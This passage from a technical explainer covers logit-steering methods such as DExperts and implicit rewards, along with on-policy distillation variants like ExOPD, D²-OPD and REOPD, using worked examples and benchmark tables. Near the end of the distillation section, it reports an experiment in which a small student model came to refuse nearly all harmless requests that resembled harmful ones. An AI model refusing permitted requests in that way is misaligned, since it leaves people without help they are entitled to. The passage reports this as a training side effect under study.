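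The students also did much better than students trained on existing public datasets. The Llama student scored 54.12 on WildBench when trained on Gemma's contrastive answers, compared with 37.19 for the best public dataset. Most of that lead came from the newer teacher, since the student scored 48.30 with Gemma's ordinary answers. Some training instructions also appeared in the benchmarks, but the lead over public datasets remained after Ichinose and colleagues removed the overlapping ones. The overlap could not have favored contrastive answers over ordinary ones, because both used the same instructions.

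### Rewriting toxic training text

Also in April 2026, Shao, Wang and colleagues used subtraction in *Detoxification for LLM* to rewrite toxic text before a model trained on it. They took a dataset of hateful statements and instructed Qwen2.5 3B to rewrite each one without the toxicity while preserving its meaning. As it wrote, they steered it away from a 0.5B model fine-tuned on the original statements.

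At each step, their program measures how much the two models' distributions differ. When they differ more, it subtracts more strongly and from more tokens, starting with those the toxic model favors most relative to the base. For each affected token, it subtracts α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit. The amount subtracted therefore depends on the arbitrary constant in the toxic model's logits, a problem that log-probabilities or a log ratio would avoid.

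The program generates 18 versions of each statement at different temperatures and selects the one that best balances low toxicity with similarity to the original meaning. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 640 of the rewritten texts. They then measured the chance of a toxic continuation on prompts about the same groups as the training data, again using 25 continuations per prompt.

| | GPT-2 XL, toxicity | GPT-2 XL, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, toxicity | Llama 2 7B, perplexity |
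|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.54 | 17.53 | 0.59 | 7.46 |
| DExperts | 0.48 | 18.12 | 0.45 | 10.57 |
| LM-Steer, which alters token embeddings | 0.42 | 19.44 | 0.46 | 11.62 |
| UniDetox | 0.42 | 11.30 | 0.28 | 7.04 |
| Trained on the rewritten texts | 0.18 | 21.45 | 0.16 | 18.42 |

UniDetox is the most similar method, since it also fine-tunes a model on text generated with contrastive decoding. Training on this text reduced toxicity more than any of the other methods did, including for a category of prejudice missing from the training data. Accuracy on academic questions fell by about one percentage point for GPT-2 XL and two for Llama.

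The subtraction made a large difference with GPT-2 XL. Texts rewritten from the instruction alone reduced toxicity only to 0.48, while adding the subtraction reduced it to 0.26, even without choosing among several versions. With Llama 2, the instruction alone reduced toxicity to 0.25 and ordinary contrastive decoding reduced it to 0.15, slightly better than the new rule. With Meta's OPT-6.7B, the instruction alone reduced it to 0.19 and the new rule to 0.16. Rewriting from the instruction alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement on these two models.

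The less toxic text was also less varied. On GPT-2 XL, a measure of variety in two-word sequences fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter continuations, which leave less room for toxic content. They propose the method for cleaning pretraining data, but fine-tuning finished models on 640 texts doesn't show how a model pretrained on a cleaned corpus would behave.

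### What written text leaves out

A student trained on the combined model's text gets much less information than the model computed. In the hotel example, steering with α = 1 gave the three words probabilities of 0.76, 0.09 and 0.15. If the combined model generates "friendly", the student's target is 1 for that word and 0 for the other two. Recovering the original proportions would take many sampled continuations of the same prefix, and the instruction datasets have only one answer per instruction. If the combined model always chose the highest-scoring token, even many continuations would not reveal the proportions.

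Changing the strength also means generating the data again. The student trains on prefixes that the combined model wrote, but when it generates text it must continue from its own, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by using the teacher's token probabilities to train the student on text the student has written.

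## Why a difference of logits can serve as a reward

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that gives every token a probability, which we can get by applying a softmax to a sum of logits. We can see what a student would learn from this teacher by treating the log ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities as a reward. The DExperts formula then gives the best tradeoff between a high reward and staying close to the base model.

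### What the DExperts formula maximises

For a fixed prefix, write r(i) = log(P⁺(i)/P⁻(i)) for the log ratio of token i, and let q be any distribution over the next token. Give q the score

J(q) = Σᵢ q(i)·r(i) − (1/α)·KL(q‖P)

The first term is the average log ratio of the tokens that q picks. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model's distribution P, where KL(q‖P) is the KL divergence with q in first place. A larger α makes the penalty cheaper. An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* proves that the DExperts distribution P̃ scores higher than any other, for every α above zero:

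1. By the DExperts formula, P̃(i) = P(i)·exp(α·r(i))/Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(i) = (1/α)·[log P̃(i) − log P(i) + log Z].
2. Substituting this into J cancels the log P terms and leaves J(q) = (1/α)·log Z − (1/α)·KL(q‖P̃).
3. Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions. The score is therefore highest at q = P̃ and nowhere else.

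The hotel example confirms this at α = 1. The log ratios of "friendly", "rude" and "waiting" are 0.69, −0.92 and 0.

| Distribution q | Probabilities of the three words | Average log ratio | KL from the base model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Expert | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| DExperts | 0.76, 0.09, 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
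| Always "friendly" | 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The three weights added up to 1.32 before renormalising, so by the proof the highest possible score is log 1.32, or 0.28. Always choosing "friendly" earns the largest reward but scores worse than the unsteered base model, because the penalty is larger than the gain in reward. The nucleus cut fits the same scheme because it gives some tokens a base probability of zero, and any q that gives them positive probability would have an infinite penalty.

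This result does not establish whether the log ratio is worth maximising. Any two models with a shared vocabulary define a log ratio, and the formula is optimal even for a useless pair. In the contrastive decoding tests, the nonsensical continuation "NetMessage" had a log ratio of about 10.5, so it would score very highly by this measure.

### Recovering a reward from two models

For some pairs, the log ratio has a firmer meaning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on language models, which is to maximise the average reward r(x, y) of an answer y to a prompt x, minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The calculation above, with whole answers in place of tokens, gives the optimal model:

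P_trained(y|x) = P_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(P_trained(y|x)/P_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Someone with only the models from before and after training can therefore compute the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Researchers call this log ratio the implicit reward.

Suppose a reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, so the log ratios of trained to reference probability are 0.38 and −0.62. These differ by 1, as the rewards do. But rewards of 11 and 10 would have produced the same model, because adding a constant to both rewards has no effect on training. The log ratio can therefore rank answers to one prompt, but it can't show whether any of them is good or compare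 answers to different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues needed only the ranking because they trained models directly on people's choices between two answers, where the constant cancels. This let them avoid building a separate reward model.

Emulated fine-tuning relies on this result when it applies the log ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its base model to a large model. Multiplying the log ratio by α gives a KL penalty weight of β/α, where β is the weight used in the small model's training. The weight therefore stays at β when α = 1 and halves when α = 2.

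The recovery is exact only if training used the KL penalty and reached the optimum. Researchers now often omit the penalty. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) set it to zero when training its teachers, and *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* also trained its experts without it. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-reward answers, and the log ratio of every other answer is minus infinity. Real training stops long before that, so the log ratio depends not only on the reward but also on how long training ran and which answers the model happened to sample.

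In many pairs, including the DExperts toxicity pair, neither model was the starting point for training the other. Bayes' rule gives another justification for using the toxicity pair's log ratio. If both models fitted their data perfectly and the two collections were equally large, the ratio would be the log odds that a text came from the non-toxic collection. That is a sensible reward, but it is only as good as the models' fit. Neither justification applies to a large model and a small one from the same family. Yang and colleagues argue that the log ratio is still a meaningful training signal when the two models differ in size, because it captures how the probabilities shift from one to the other, though they expect it to be noisier.

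### On-policy distillation and its signal for each token

On-policy distillation trains a student to match a frozen teacher's next-token predictions at every position in the student's own answers. It usually minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(P_S‖P_T), which is large when the student often writes tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. Ordinary distillation on text written by the teacher corresponds to minimizing the forward divergence, KL(P_T‖P_S), which is large when the student gives low probability to tokens that the teacher often uses.

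For a token that the student has just written, the signal is

log P_T(token) − log P_S(token)

The reward is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. In the hotel example, the student starts as a copy of the base model, and the teacher is the DExperts distribution at α = 1.

| | "friendly" | "rude" | "waiting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
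| Teacher | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Signal | 0.42 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Average push on the student's logit | 0.31 | −0.30 | −0.01 |

The push on a token is the student's probability for it multiplied by the difference between its signal and the average signal, so tokens with above-average signals are pushed up and the rest are not. The average is minus the KL divergence from student to teacher, which is −0.21 here and can never be positive. The signal for "Waiting" is close to the average, so the token barely moves at first.

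A difference of logits can provide a reward at every token, so a 1,000-token solution gets 1,000 rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics gives only one, when the answer is finished. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* compares the two models on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, instead of only on the token the student wrote, which makes training less noisy. Comparing them on the entire vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would require moving too much data between processors.

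A token that the student almost never writes gets almost no push, however much more probability the teacher gives it, because the student's probability multiplies the push. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, tested this with a coding task that required programming interfaces published after the student model's release. The student had difficulty learning these interfaces through distillation with the reverse divergence, but learned them with the forward divergence, still computed on the student's own text. When the student could already do part of a task, the reverse divergence worked as well as the forward divergence or better.

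Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in mathematics in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They gave a 1.5B student hundreds of attempts at each problem from three years of the AIME competition. Before distillation, the student solved 73 of the problems at least once. After distillation, it solved 65 with one teacher and 63 with another, all among the original 73, although its accuracy on a single attempt had risen considerably. The comparison was not quite even, because the untrained student got extra attempts at problems that only the trained one had solved. The result still suggests that most of the gain came from making correct answers more frequent.

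### Distillation as reinforcement learning

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues showed that on-policy distillation is a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Write S(y), T(y) and R(y) for the probabilities that the student, the teacher and a reference model give to a whole answer y. Distillation minimises the average of log S(y) − log T(y) over answers that the student writes, which is the same as maximising the average of

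log T(y) − log S(y)

Subtracting log R(y) from both terms changes nothing:

[log T(y) − log R(y)] − [log S(y) − log R(y)]

The average of the first bracket is the average log ratio of teacher to reference, and the average of the second is the KL divergence from student to reference. Distillation therefore maximises a reward, log(T(y)/R(y)), minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with equal weights (β = 1 in the notation of Rafailov and colleagues).

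The derivation works for any reference model because R cancels. If R is the teacher from before its own reinforcement learning, the reward is the implicit reward of that training. If R gives every token the same probability, the reward is the teacher's log-probability, and the penalty becomes a bonus for varied output. Cui and colleagues describe distillation the second way. The student's training is identical in both cases, so the equivalence doesn't determine which reward is the true one. The choice of reference starts to matter when the reward gets more weight than the penalty. Yang and colleagues used this weighting to train students to outperform their teachers.

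With the DExperts distribution as teacher and the base model as reference, the reward for a token is log(P̃(i)/P(i)), which equals α·r(i) − log Z. Because log Z is the same for every token at a fixed prefix, distilling the combined model into a student maximises J, the score from the start of the section. In the hotel example, the student's J begins at 0.07 and can reach 0.28. The difference, 0.21, is the initial KL divergence from student to teacher.

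Reading the teacher as a reward also draws attention to a way of failing. A teacher may write well and still score other models' text badly. Cui and colleagues compared two pairs of models on the AIME problems:

| | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student before distillation | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1.5B student after distillation | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
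| Its teacher, JustRL-1.5B | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| 1.7B student before distillation | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 1.7B student after distillation | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Its teacher, Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

Qwen3-4B rarely wrote overlong or repetitive answers. But when Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained 1.7B student's answers by average signal per token, the overlong and repetitive ones ranked highest. One plausible reason is that text which has already repeated itself many times is easy to predict, so even a good model gives the next repetition a high probability. Excluding answers that hit the length limit from training raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points. A combined teacher could have the same weakness, since its probabilities are just as untested on text that none of its members would write.

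### Whole texts and single tokens

The proof about J holds the prefix fixed, but each token also determines the prefix for later ones. Suppose the aim is to maximise the log ratio of the whole text, minus 1/α times the KL divergence between distributions over whole texts. The optimum then gives each text a probability proportional to

P(y)·(P⁺(y)/P⁻(y))^α

Generating from this distribution one token at a time requires the total weight of all the texts that begin with a given token. Token i therefore gets the weight

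P(i)·(P⁺(i)/P⁻(i))^α·V(i)

V(i) is the product of all the later tokens' ratios, each raised to the power α, averaged over the base model's possible continuations after token i. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, derive the same structure for a product of several teachers, and point out that renormalising the product at each token doesn't give the right probabilities. DExperts renormalises at each token, so it leaves out V.

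Moving the hotel example back one word shows the effect. After "The hotel staff", suppose the base model gives "were" and "left" a probability of 0.5 each, and the expert and anti-expert agree about both. After "were", the last word is one of the three in the table, with an average ratio of 1.32 under the base model. After "left", the two experts also agree about the last word, so the average ratio is 1. DExperts leaves "were" at 0.5. The optimum for whole texts raises it to 1.32/2.32, or 0.57, because "friendly" can follow "were". The score for the whole text is 0.148 at the optimum and 0.139 with DExperts, a small loss over two words.

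DExperts discards Z when it renormalises at each step. This does no harm at a fixed prefix, but Z depends on the prefix (it was 1.32 after "were" and 1 after "left"), so discarding it matters once the model can choose between prefixes. A student distilled from the DExperts distribution has the same problem, because its teacher has already been renormalised. Reinforcement learning would instead aim at the whole-text optimum if it used the pair's unnormalised log ratios as rewards and credited each token with the rewards that follow.

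The gap disappears when the base model and the anti-expert are the same and α is 1, because P(i)·P⁺(i)/P⁻(i) is then just P⁺(i). The weight of a continuation is its probability under the expert, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all continuations. V is therefore 1 for every token, and both methods return the expert. Ordinary on-policy distillation from a single teacher meets these conditions because the reference model is both base and anti-expert, so the result of Yang and colleagues is exact for whole answers.

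*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why the expert's log ratio already accounts for future reward. After reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, β times a token's log ratio equals the token's own reward plus the change in value, which measures the reward still to come. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 1. If the reference model would finish a problem correctly half the time, the value is log(0.5·e + 0.5), or 0.62. After a good step that raises its chances to 90%, the value is 0.93. The log ratio for that step is the difference, about 0.31, so the trained model takes the step about 1.37 times as often as the reference model does, even though the step itself earns nothing.

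In proxy-tuning, the log ratio contains the value of a step for the small model, but the large model has to continue from there. A step that sets up a calculation, for example, may be valuable only if the model that continues would get the calculation right. The gap between token-by-token decoding and the whole-text optimum also returns when α isn't 1. With the hotel base model as anti-expert and α = 2, the average weight over the three words is 1.05 instead of 1. This average exceeds 1 wherever the expert and base model differ, so the whole-text optimum favors passages where fine-tuning changed the model most.

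Including V can help or hurt. In a small GPT-2 test by Chan and colleagues, multiplying the probabilities of whole texts gave "Carl Sagan", while multiplying token by token gave "a great guy". But Di and colleagues construct an example where looking ahead hurts. An expert with a weight of 0.9 gives the correct first token a probability of 0.99 and is equally confident about every token after that. If the first token is wrong, it gives both options 0.5 from then on. A second teacher, with a weight of 0.1, always gives both options 0.5. For a text of one token, the weighted product gives the correct token a probability of 0.98. For 40 tokens, their formula gives it 0.85, and from 68 tokens on the wrong token is more likely, because the many uncertain continuations that follow it together outweigh the few confident ones that follow the correct token.

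Distillation involves a similar choice during training. The exact gradient of the reverse divergence over whole answers credits each token with its own signal and those of all later tokens, because each token influences the ones that follow. According to *GR-OPD* (2026), the 2024 method MiniLLM separated these immediate and long-term parts. Most current implementations keep only the immediate signal. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that this gives a biased estimate of the whole-answer gradient, but its variance is much lower. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives upper bounds on the variance that grow with the square of the answer's length for the immediate signal alone, and with the fourth power when later signals are included.

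Leaving out the later signals can also give a better student. Strauss and colleagues prove that including them has the same effect as multiplying the teacher's probability for each token by exp(−D), where D is the divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations after that token. Suppose the teacher begins its reply to a harmless request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. If D is 3 after "Sure" but only 0.5 after "Sorry", because refusals are short and predictable, the student's target becomes 25% "Sure" and 75% "Sorry". The distortion fades as the student learns to continue like the teacher, but by then the student may hardly ever write "Sure". In their experiment, a Qwen3-8B teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A 1.7B student trained with the later signals refused nearly all of these requests, while students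 trained on the immediate signal alone did not have this problem.

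## Training a student past its teacher

In ordinary on-policy distillation, the signal log T − log S is zero for every token once the student matches its teacher, so the student stops learning. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed ExOPD, a version that trains the student toward a target beyond the teacher. They had shown that distillation is reinforcement learning with equal weights on the reward and the KL penalty. ExOPD multiplies the reward by a number λ, usually 1.25, and leaves the penalty unchanged.

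### The extrapolated target

As before, S, T and R are the probabilities that the student, teacher and reference model give to a text or token. ExOPD maximises the average of λ·log(T/R) minus the KL divergence from student to reference. The distribution that does this best is proportional to

R·(T/R)^λ = T·(T/R)^(λ−1)

The left side is the DExperts formula with the reference model as both base and anti-expert, the teacher as expert, and λ as the strength. At λ = 1, the last factor on the right side disappears and the target is the teacher. Above 1, the target exaggerates the teacher's differences from the reference. The target can also be written as steering with an anti-expert alone, (1 + α)z⁺ − αz⁻, with strength α = λ − 1, so λ = 1.25 corresponds to a mild strength of 0.25.

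In the hotel example, let the reference be the base model and the teacher the DExperts distribution at α = 1.

| λ | "friendly" | "rude" | "waiting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1 (teacher) | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

ExOPD is therefore plain distillation with a different teacher, as *GFD-OPD* (2026) shows in a short derivation. That paper applies the same idea to diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in many small steps. Each step draws from a normal distribution, and extrapolating between two normal distributions with the same spread only moves the mean. In language models, extrapolation can also change the shape of the distribution over tokens.

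During training, the reward for a token that the student has written is

λ(log T − log R) − (log S − log R)

which can be rearranged as

(log T − log S) + (λ − 1)(log T − log R)

The first bracket is the ordinary distillation signal, and the second pushes the student past the teacher. Once the student matches the teacher, the first bracket is zero, but at λ = 1.25 the second still gives "friendly" a reward of 0.10 and "rude" a reward of −0.30. The student therefore keeps moving in the same direction until it reaches the target, where every token has the same reward.

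The paper by Yang and colleagues gives the formula for this quantity with the opposite sign. That formula would be correct as a loss to minimise, but as a reward it would drive the student away from the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026), which uses ExOPD in its experiments, gives the reward with the correct sign.

### Tests with a teacher of the same size

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode turned off. They trained one copy on mathematics with reinforcement learning and another on code, then distilled each of these teachers back into the original model, which also served as the reference. Mathematics scores are averages over four sets of 30 competition problems, with 32 answers per problem, and code scores are averages over three benchmarks.

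| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 | – |
| Plain distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The student passed its teacher in both subjects. In mathematics, it did so after 50 training steps and about 51,000 written answers. The teacher wrote twice as many answers in its 100 extra steps and improved by less. Values of λ between 0 and 1 produced students with accuracy and answer length between those of the original model and the teacher, as expected from the formula. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable, and accuracy fell.

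The gain over plain distillation in mathematics was 1.5 points, or about 58 of 3,840 answers. Yang and colleagues also chose 1.25 after trying several values on the same benchmarks, which favors ExOPD slightly. They kept that value for their other experiments. In one, a single student learned from both teachers and scored 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in code, again above each teacher in its own subject. Plain distillation scored 46.4 and 60.6.

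A better teacher left less room for improvement. After 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, the mathematics teacher scored 51.9 and the ExOPD student 52.2. Further reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score more than extrapolating from the weaker teacher had, but it took much more compute. In code, the student still beat the longer-trained teacher by 1.2 points.

### Larger teachers and the choice of reference

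When the teacher is much larger than the student, the training target lies beyond the teacher, but the student still scores below the teacher. Yang and colleagues' 30B Qwen3 teacher averaged 59.7 in mathematics. A 1.7B student reached 13.5 with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, 23.1 with plain distillation and 25.4 with ExOPD. A 4B student reached 35.1, 42.6 and 45.3 respectively.

In these runs, the reference was the student's own starting model. The log ratio between a 30B teacher and a 1.7B student reflects every difference between them, including knowledge that the student may be too small to hold, and ExOPD amplifies all of these differences. Comparing the teacher with the model from which its reinforcement learning began is cleaner, because their log ratio isolates the effect of that training. Yang and colleagues call this change of reference "reward correction".

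The method requires the teacher's earlier version, which they didn't have for the 30B teacher, so they couldn't test it there. With their own 4B teachers and a 1.7B student, it improved ExOPD's average in both mathematics and code. It also takes more compute, because it runs a 4B reference instead of a 1.7B one.

The student's starting model can also bring differences in writing style into the log ratio. A later paper, *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), compared a 4B teacher with a 1.7B student on 8,192 of the student's answers to mathematics problems. The average gap in log-probability was 3.5 times larger at style and formatting words than at numbers, operators and other mathematical tokens. Extrapolating from such a student would strengthen the teacher's writing style along with its mathematics.

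### How rare tokens take over

Yang and colleagues attribute the trouble at λ = 1.5 to the student exploiting errors in the reward. A few tokens have very large log ratios by accident, and a higher λ trains the student to give them more probability. The same weakness let "mesmerizing" dominate the hotel example, but extrapolation starts from the teacher's probabilities, so only a more extreme ratio would do damage.

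Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.0000001, a ratio of 10,000, while the two models otherwise agree. The target gives the token a probability of about 1% at λ = 1.25, about 9% at λ = 1.5, and about 91% at λ = 2. Even 1% matters if the situation recurs often in an answer of several thousand tokens.

A student does not reach a bad target immediately, because training barely changes the probability of tokens that the student almost never writes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ErrOPD* by training teachers to end a list of eight items after the seventh in about 20% of their answers. The students almost never made this mistake at the start, and none had picked it up after 42 steps of plain distillation. At λ = 1.40, the mistake became clearly more common in only one of the six student-teacher pairs, and results for that pair varied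 greatly between runs.

However, Li and colleagues found that students that already made the mistake occasionally did reach the extrapolated target rate. If the teacher makes the mistake 20% of the time and the reference makes it 1% of the time, that target is 36% at λ = 1.25 and 47% at λ = 1.40. ExOPD can thus produce a student that makes its teacher's mistake more often than the teacher does. Standard tests may miss this, since the Qwen3 models made the inherited mistake when sampling but not when always choosing the most likely token.

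### A limit on the distance from the teacher

A fixed λ moves the target far from the teacher where the teacher and reference disagree strongly, and hardly at all where they agree. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, November 2026) sets the distance separately, by requiring the KL divergence from the target to the teacher to be at most a chosen number ε at every prefix.

Their target still has the form of the teacher's probability multiplied by exp(β·d), where d is a token's log ratio and β corresponds to λ − 1. The program starts with a large β, set by a mild penalty on distance. If the resulting target exceeds the limit, it searches for the β that just meets the limit. In the main tests, β starts at 19, compared with 0.25 for ExOPD. The method therefore starts with very aggressive extrapolation and relies on the limit to reduce it.

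Such a limit restricts how much probability any group of rare tokens can gain. Let the teacher give the group a total probability ρ and the target give it w. Counting only whether a token belongs to the group can't increase a KL divergence, so

ε ≥ w·log(w/ρ) + (1 − w)·log((1 − w)/(1 − ρ))

The terms w·log w and (1 − w)·log(1 − w) together are never below −log 2, and −(1 − w)·log(1 − ρ) is never negative. Dropping the latter and rearranging gives

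w ≤ (ε + log 2)/log(1/ρ)

For ε = 0.1 and a teacher probability of one in a million, the right side is 0.793/13.8, or about 6%. This simple bound is loose, and solving the first inequality exactly gives a maximum of about 1.2%. A fixed β imposes no such limit. At β = 1, overestimating the log ratio by 13.8 is enough to raise the same token to 50%. The squared error in the log ratio, averaged over tokens using the teacher's probabilities as weights, would still be only about 0.0002, so the signal could look very accurate despite this error.

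Fang and colleagues used much looser limits than 0.1. At ε = 1, the target can put all its probability on any token to which the teacher gives at least 0.37, and it can raise a token's probability from one in a million to almost 10%.

The method differs from ExOPD in three other ways. It combines two log ratios, which compare the teacher with its starting model and with the student's starting model, and gives more weight to the ratio whose starting model is closer to the teacher. It considers only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. It also trains with the forward KL divergence instead of the reverse.

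The tests used three Qwen3 teacher-student pairs, and each student had only been pretrained. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions, with 16 answers per problem.

| | 8B teacher, 4B student | 4B teacher, 1.7B student | 30B teacher, 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 19.58 | 4.84 | 27.35 |
| Plain distillation | 27.57 | 14.22 | 38.91 |
| ExOPD | 32.08 | 20.02 | 33.78 |
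| Best other method | 37.74 | 20.80 | 44.51 |
| D²-OPD | 47.19 | 22.31 | 46.27 |
| Teacher | 77.80 | 34.67 | 78.44 |

D²-OPD scored highest with every pair, and with the first it beat plain distillation by 19.62 points. All the students remained well below their teachers. In the 30B column, the second-best method is Direct-OPD, which adds a teacher's training change to the student's starting point. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise. For example, ExOPD at λ = 1 is mathematically the same as plain distillation but scored 26.08 on the first pair, 1.49 points lower.

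Removing parts of the method on the first pair shows where the gain came from.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.19 |
| No limit on KL distance | 43.30 |
| No limit and no penalty on distance | 42.73 |
| Only the teacher's starting model as reference | 44.27 |
| Only the student's starting model as reference | 45.12 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 44.36 |
| No extrapolation | 34.22 |

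Extrapolation accounts for 13 of the 19.62 points. The limit on distance matters less than one would expect from the argument about rare tokens. With neither the limit nor the penalty, the target puts nearly all its probability on whichever of the teacher's top 16 tokens has the highest log ratio, yet the student still scored 42.73, better than every rival method. The restriction to 16 tokens may provide much of the protection against rare tokens, as the plausibility mask does in contrastive decoding. Fang and colleagues did not test the method without this restriction.

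The best limit also varies. On the first pair, values of ε from 1 to 8 gave scores between 45.00 and 47.83 with no clear trend. On the 30B pair, the score rose steadily from 43.21 at ε = 1 to 48.45 at ε = 16, the loosest limit tested. At ε = 1 on that pair, D²-OPD would have scored below two of the methods it was compared with. Fang and colleagues chose ε = 4 for the 30B pair because it made the limit take effect about as often as on the first pair, not because of the test scores.

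### Extrapolating where student and teacher agree

*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) leaves the ordinary distillation signal unchanged and adjusts only the extra push. It replaces λ with 1 + γq, where q is a weight for each token and γ is a strength for each batch of answers, both between 0 and 1.

The weight q depends on how closely the student and teacher agree about the token that the student has just written. With x for log T − log S, it is

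q = exp(−(eˣ − x − 1)/0.007)

If the two models give the token the same probability, q is 1. If the teacher's probability is about 10% higher, q falls to 0.48, and if it is 65% higher, q is nearly zero. On tokens where the models clearly disagree, the ordinary signal still pulls the student toward the teacher, but nothing pushes the student beyond it. The strength γ increases when tokens on which the models agree account for more of the total log ratio between teacher and reference, and decreases when those log ratios are large.

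The experiments closely followed those of Yang and colleagues, using the same kind of 4B student and teachers, so they also serve as a retest of ExOPD. The code averages here weight every problem equally and are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| | Mathematics | Code | Both teachers, mathematics | Both teachers, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 45.99 | 63.49 | 45.99 | 63.49 |
| Plain distillation | 46.28 | 62.55 | 46.43 | 61.99 |
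| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 47.47 | 61.72 | 46.98 | 62.90 |
| REOPD | 47.66 | 63.45 | 47.01 | 63.32 |

The mathematics result held up, but with the code teacher alone, ExOPD did worse than plain distillation. With a λ of 1.5, ExOPD would have scored 63.60, slightly better than REOPD. The best fixed λ therefore depends on the subject, and REOPD's main advantage is that it comes close to the best score without a search for λ. In mathematics, REOPD's lead over ExOPD was 0.19 points, or about seven answers out of 3,840.

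Without the token weights, the mathematics score fell to 43.39, below plain distillation. Changing γ during training wasn't essential, since the token weights with a fixed γ of 0.25 also scored 47.66. By the end of training, γ was close to its maximum of 1 and the average λ was about 1.85, far above the level at which ExOPD had become unstable. High strengths evidently do less harm when they apply only where the models already agree. However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, and the weights can't detect a mistake that the student and teacher share.

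### Extrapolating a model's own training

The same formula works without a separate teacher. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) alternates between reinforcement learning and distillation. In each round, the model answers questions that have checkable solutions and learns from the rewards. *RISE* then creates a teacher by extrapolating the change between an earlier version of the model and the updated one. Finally, it distills that teacher into the model, reusing the answers from the reinforcement learning step.

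The extrapolation can use either the log-probabilities or the weights. With log-probabilities, the teacher is

log P_earlier + λ(log P_updated − log P_earlier) + constant

which is the ExOPD target, with the earlier version as reference. With weights, the program applies the same sum to the models' parameters and runs the resulting model as the teacher. For a very small change the two nearly coincide. Summing log-probabilities avoids building another model, while extrapolating the weights gives a real model whose predictions at different positions fit together. The strength, which the paper calls β, starts at 1.2 and falls gradually to 1.

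| Average over six mathematics tests | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.2 | 31.3 | 27.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 60.0 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| RISE, log-probabilities | 62.5 | 50.2 | 56.4 |
| RISE, weights | 62.7 | 49.2 | 53.7 |

Neither version was consistently better in mathematics. On two multi-step tasks, extrapolating the weights raised the success rate from 75.0% to 84.4% for household chores in a text game and from 63.3% to 74.2% for online shopping. Extrapolating the log-probabilities gave 78.1% and 68.0%. Each round took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as reinforcement learning alone. A second pass of reinforcement learning with a similar number of updates raised the Qwen3 scores only to 60.5 and 47.3.

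The size of the gain depends on which earlier version the program uses for comparison. The 1.7B model scored 46.2 with the previous round and 50.2 with a slowly moving average of past versions. OLMo3 did better with the previous round, scoring 56.4, compared with 50.1 for the average. Li and colleagues chose the better option for each model family, so someone training a new model would have to find out which works better.

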